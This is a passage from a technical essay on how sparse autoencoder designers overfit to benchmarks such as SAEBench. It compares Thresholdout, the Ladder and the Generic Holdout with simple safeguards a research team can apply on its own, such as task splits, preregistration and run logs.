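where $v$ is the sampling variance of the measured gain on a single example. With SAEBench's 4,000 training examples as the fixed cost and the figures above, this is about 600. The existing 1,000 test examples per task are therefore already more than enough, and further money should go to concepts.

Adding examples is more useful than adding concepts only if design changes affect nearly all concepts alike, so that $\tau$ is small. New concepts also add less when they resemble the old ones, because the effective number of items then grows more slowly than the actual number. A language model asked for 100 concepts may return variations on a few themes, which is another reason to draw concepts at random from a stated list, as Gulko and colleagues did. The analysis should then treat the concepts as a random sample, so that the reported uncertainty applies to the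 whole list. That uncertainty still wouldn't cover concepts outside the list, and a list of things familiar to most English speakers leaves out much of what safety researchers want to find inside a model.

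## How much would restricted or noisy feedback help?

New test items no longer provide an independent test once designers act on the scores. A benchmark's operator can keep the items useful for longer by hiding them and revealing less about each score, because designs can then adapt to the items only through the feedback designers receive. Computer scientists have proved guarantees for several ways of doing this, but the guarantees require far more items than SAEBench has. An SAE team would probably gain more from simple rules that it can follow on its own.

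### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout for an analyst who can explore a training set freely but can query the holdout set only through an algorithm. Each query is for an average between 0 and 1, such as a probe's accuracy. For SAEs, the training set could be the public probing examples, and the holdout set could be a hidden sample of the same kind.

The algorithm has a threshold $T$, a noise level $\sigma$ and a budget $B$. It works as follows:

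1. Add random noise to $T$ to get a working threshold.
2. When a question arrives, refuse to answer if the budget has run out.
3. Otherwise, compute the average on both sets. Compare the difference between them with the working threshold plus a fresh noise value.
4. If the difference is no larger, return the training average unchanged.
5. If it is larger, return the holdout average plus a third noise value, reduce the budget by one and redraw the noise in the working threshold.

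The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero, with scales of $2\sigma$, $4\sigma$ and $\sigma$ for the three uses.

With a threshold of 0.04, if a design scores 0.83 on the training set and 0.81 on the holdout set, its designer will usually get back 0.83 and learn only that the two scores roughly agree. If the scores are 0.86 and 0.79, the designer will usually get back something like 0.80, and the budget falls by one.

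The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, a property best known from the protection of personal records in databases. If $S$ and $S'$ are two datasets that differ in one item, and $O$ is any set of possible outputs, an algorithm $A$ with this property satisfies

$$P(A(S) \in O) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(A(S') \in O).$$

This limits overfitting because a design can't closely suit an item that had almost no influence on it. With a different biography in one place in the holdout set, the designer would have received nearly the same answers and produced nearly the same designs. The final design is therefore at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely to be right about the original biography as about a fresh one. Averaging over all items gives

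$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \mathbb{E}[\text{true accuracy}].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, designs with an average true accuracy of 0.80 can't score above 0.841 on average. Dwork and colleagues prove a stronger version that holds with high probability. The protection applies whatever the designer does with the answers, but it weakens each time the algorithm releases a noisy holdout average. For $n$ holdout items, $\varepsilon$ is $2B/(\sigma n)$. Answers that only confirm agreement don't increase $\varepsilon$.

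To test Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 attributes of random noise and a random yes-or-no label. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. With an ordinary holdout set, the classifier's accuracy appeared to be over 63%, but its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the classifier essentially did not overfit to the holdout set.

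In a second version, 20 attributes carried a weak signal, enough for about 61% accuracy if the analyst had known which ones to use. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so its noise hadn't hidden the signal.

These simulations used a threshold of 0.04, so a reported accuracy could be wrong by about that much. That error is small compared with a false gain of 0.13, but it is too large for comparing SAEs. A designer who had gained 0.03 by fitting the public examples would usually get the whole gain confirmed.

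### The Ladder

A leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best entry so far, which lets Blum and Hardt use a simpler method, the Ladder. It has one setting, the step size $\eta$. If a new score beats the best released score by more than $\eta$, the Ladder releases it, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the best released score.

The following trace uses invented sparse-probing scores and a step of 0.035, the smallest difference that Chanin considers reliable for one-latent probing.

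| Design | Actual score | Score to beat | Score the designer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.704 | None | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.728 | 0.735 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.741 | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| 4 | 0.765 | 0.770 | 0.735 |
| 5 | 0.752 | 0.770 | 0.735 |
| 6 | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.770 |

The designer learns that designs 3 and 6 were clear improvements, but not that design 4 scored higher than design 5. If design 4's lead over design 3 was luck, the Ladder has stopped the designer from building on it. If the lead was real, the designer may drop a good idea, although the gain can still count later if another change takes the combined gain past the next step.

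The error rate follows from counting bits. Scores can rise by a step of $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times, so everything the designer has seen can be described in roughly $1/\eta$ bits, ignoring logarithms. Feedback of that size can cause an error of about $\sqrt{1/(\eta n)}$, and the step itself adds an error of $\eta$. These two errors are equal when $\eta^3 = 1/n$, so the total error is of order $n^{-1/3}$.

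For 1,000 items, $n^{-1/3}$ is 0.1, but BeFOND led Matryoshka SAEs by only 0.015 on one-latent probing, and Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs were within 0.002 of each other. Blum and Hardt's full theorem gives an even looser bound. After 100 trials, with the best choice of step and 95% confidence, the released score is within about 0.33 of the best design's true accuracy.

In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) improved the rate to $n^{-0.4}$ by adding noise to both the comparison and the released score. He also proved that no method whose released scores stay close to the actual ones can do better than $n^{-1/3}$. The table compares these two rates with $n^{-1/2}$, the rate for designs fixed in advance. It omits logarithms and constants; including them would make most of the figures larger.

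| What counts as an item | Number of items | Fixed designs | Ladder with noise | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task in sae-probes | 113 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Each test example in one task | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Each test example in the original probing | 35,000 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| Each test example in sae-probes | about 220,000 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.017 |

Even with 220,000 independent examples, the Ladder's rate is slightly larger than BeFOND's lead.

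Blum and Hardt also offer a version that doesn't require choosing a step size. It releases a score if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the item-by-item difference between the new design and the previous best. Similar SAEs make similar mistakes, so the required improvement can be much smaller. If two probes disagree on 5% of 1,000 items, the standard error is about 0.007. But an equally good design would pass about one time in six. Blum and Hardt call their use of the test mainly heuristic.

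This version still did well in their experiments. When they attacked it with random answers on 4,000 labels, the false gain was no larger than chance would produce from the same number of guesses. They also rescored 1,785 real entries to a Kaggle competition, and the top ten hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result is evidence that the Ladder does little harm, but not that it helps.

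The Ladder can keep a separate record for each team, but this works only if nobody has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) puts the number of items needed for an error of $\epsilon$ at roughly $M/\epsilon^3$ for $M$ accounts. For an error of 0.01, that is about a million items per account. SAE designers also build on each other's published designs, so even honest teams behave a little like one designer with many accounts.

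### The Generic Holdout

Designers need detailed scores mainly while developing a design. A yes or no may be enough to confirm a finished one. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes that the analyst explore one part of the data freely, then submit a claim and a test of it to the holdout set. The analyst may learn only whether the claim passed, not its p-value or any other sign of how close it came.

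For an SAE, the claim might be that a new design beats BatchTopK on a hidden set of concepts. Suppose the designer submits at most $s$ designs and stops once $k$ of them have passed. If each test would pass a false claim with probability at most $p$, the chance of confirming any false claim is at most

$$s^k p.$$

With $k = 1$, this is the usual correction for $s$ tests fixed in advance, even though the designer may change the design after every failure. Every answer before the first success is "fail", so the designer can't use the answers to fit the next design to particular hidden items.

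The correction is small enough to be practical. If the 113 probing tasks are equivalent to about 30 independent ones and a design's true gain varies between concepts by four percentage points, the average gain has a standard error of about 0.7 points. A single design would have to gain about 1.2 points to pass at the 5% level. With up to 20 attempts, a design would need just over 2 points, and with up to 100, about 2.4. Allowing two successes in 20 attempts would raise the threshold to about 2.7 points.

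Thresholdout uses up part of its budget each time a design badly overfits, while the Generic Holdout uses up its budget when it confirms a good design, so it can reject a great many bad designs but confirm only a few good ones. Nakkiran and Błasiok argue that the Generic Holdout is more useful for exploration, which produces many bad hypotheses. This applies well to SAE design, because most changes to an architecture fail.

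The drawback is that a pass doesn't show how large the gain is. A design that just passed probably benefited a little from chance, so its score on the same items would overstate the gain anyway. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping another small holdout set to measure the claims that pass.

### Who would run the hidden test?

None of these methods works if designers have the test data, because they can compute the exact score themselves. SAEBench's code and data are public, so adding noise to its output wouldn't help. For these methods to work, someone would have to host new, private test items and run the evaluation for everyone.

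The computing would be manageable. An SAE with 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B is about 1.2 gigabytes, and sparse probing takes about three minutes per SAE, so a host could test 100 SAEs in around five hours. In BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task*, the organisers already run the entries on MIB's private test.

A host also has to count every question, including repeats. If each answer had fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, a designer could submit the same SAE 100 times and average the answers to reduce the standard deviation to 0.002.

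Hosting conflicts with two aims of SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues want a single script to run every evaluation, and they require all metrics to be deterministic and reproducible. Outsiders can't reproduce a score without the items, and noisy answers aren't deterministic. The basic Ladder adds no noise, but its answer depends on earlier submissions. In the trace above, design 4 received 0.735 but would have received 0.770 if submitted first. A host could publish the items and noise values after retiring a test set so anyone could check the old results, but each release would then require a new set of items.

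Competing designers must also trust the host. Several SAEBench developers design SAEs themselves, so workshop organisers who don't compete would be a better choice.

Small test sets are a harder problem. With 1,000 items and a noise level $\sigma$ of 0.01, one unit of Thresholdout's budget gives $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The bound would then allow designs with an average true accuracy of 0.80 to score as high as 0.98 on average. The noise added when comparing training and holdout scores would also have a standard deviation of about 0.06, far more than the usual gap between SAE variants.

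Dwork and colleagues' full theorem requires even more data: about 1.4 million items to keep 100 answers within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence and a budget of one. A host with that many items could split them into 100 separate holdout sets, use each once, and get every answer within 0.02 of the truth. Thresholdout does better than separate holdout sets only when there are far more questions. SAEBench would use up questions quickly, because evaluating one SAE returns dozens of scores and each counts as a separate question.

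### Do the worst-case guarantees matter?

These calculations are arguably too conservative for SAE research. The proofs cover every possible strategy, including deliberate attacks, which SAE research doesn't face, and ordinary entrants to Kaggle competitions overfitted very little. Dwork and colleagues used a lower threshold and less noise in their simulation than their proof requires, and the method still worked.

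Kaggle got its results with much simpler rules. Besides ranking everyone on private data at the end, it mainly limits how often contestants can submit and rounds the public scores slightly, according to Blum and Hardt. Limiting submissions is more useful than rounding, which does little against their majority-vote attack. On one-latent probing, luck should raise the best score among 100 equally good designs by about 0.023, but the best among five by only about 0.010.

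A competition on AIcrowd combines several of these ideas. The organiser explains in *Phase 1 final evaluation question* that every entry runs on 50 public and 50 private neural networks. Each team then chooses at most two entries, which the organisers rerun on newly generated networks. Teams can use the public scores to guide development, and the final comparison is fair even if a team has fitted the public networks closely. A similar design would suit SAEs better than Thresholdout or the Ladder. SAEBench could serve as the public stage, and a few hidden pass-or-fail tests each year as the final one. This would need no added noise, and designers could keep using the open code.

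In an automated search, the team running the AI agent controls what the agent can read, so it can act as its own host by hiding the test data and returning only "keep" or "discard". The limits based on counting bits then apply, unless someone on the team studies the exact scores and rewrites the agent's instructions.

### What a team can do alone

Most SAE designers don't have a host, but they can still limit how much their own decisions depend on the test items.

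| Measure | What it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring gains below the minimum reliable difference | Evaluation noise | Rejects most small real gains unless the team repeats the evaluation |
| Logging every trial | Unreported selection | Little computing, but some effort and published failures |
| Fixing the analysis beforehand | Choosing whichever metric or setting improved | Unexpected gains need a second test |
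| Holding back a model or layer | Fitting one model or layer | A second set of trained SAEs |
| Splitting tasks into design and confirmation halves | Fitting the tasks | A standard error about 40% larger |

Ignoring small gains works like applying the Ladder voluntarily. If the team evaluates each SAE only once, it would reject many real improvements. A change that truly adds 0.02 to one-latent probing would pass the threshold of 0.035 only about 12% of the time. With five runs per SAE, the threshold falls to about 0.013, and the same change would pass almost 90% of the time. The extra runs take about 12 minutes per SAE.

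Readers can use a log of all runs to judge how much selection may have inflated a result, though keeping a log doesn't reduce overfitting. Automated searches produce one with almost no extra work. Human designers have to record the runs they abandoned, and they can't log what they absorbed from other people's benchmark results.

Fixing the analysis means writing down the metric, the number of latents, the sparsity range and the number of seeds before the final evaluation. If Chanin's 34 metrics were independent, a change with no effect would produce at least one apparently reliable improvement 58% of the time. The real figure is lower because some metrics are closely related. SAE designers can explore freely first and fix only the final comparison. This avoids most of the slowdown behind the usual complaint, mentioned by Nakkiran and Błasiok, that preregistration slows science by preventing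 researchers from exploring.

Holding back a model or layer is the most expensive measure, because the team has to train both the new design and the baseline again. By Chanin's estimate, a careful test of one change can easily cost more than $1,000, and a second model would at least double that. Gemma-2-9B is a reasonable choice, since Karvonen and colleagues have already scored Google's public SAEs for it. Another layer of Gemma-2-2B would be cheaper and let the team keep using RAVEL, whose SAEBench data work only with that model. But if the team reuses the same texts, this measure can't detect overfitting to them.

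Splitting the tasks addresses overfitting most directly. A team could tune its design on half of the 113 sae-probes tasks and score the finished design once on the other half. It should keep tasks from the same source together, so that it doesn't tune on one question about New York addresses and test on another. The seven tasks that also appear in SAEBench's original probing metric belong in the design half, because the team has probably already seen those scores. That metric is harder to split, since its 35 tasks come from only five datasets.

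Estimates from half of the tasks are less precise, because that half provides only about as much information as 15 independent tasks. The standard error of an average gain rises from 0.7 to 1.0 points, so a two-point gain would be 1.9 standard errors above zero instead of 2.7. The split also can't undo earlier tuning. If the team starts from a Matryoshka SAE that other designers have tuned on all 113 tasks, both halves have already influenced the design.

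The difference between a team's gains on the two halves also estimates its overfitting. A single team would learn little from it, because the difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points. But if 20 teams each drew their own random split and published both gains, the average difference would have a standard error of about 0.33 points, which would be small enough to detect average overfitting of about 0.9 points without any new test items.
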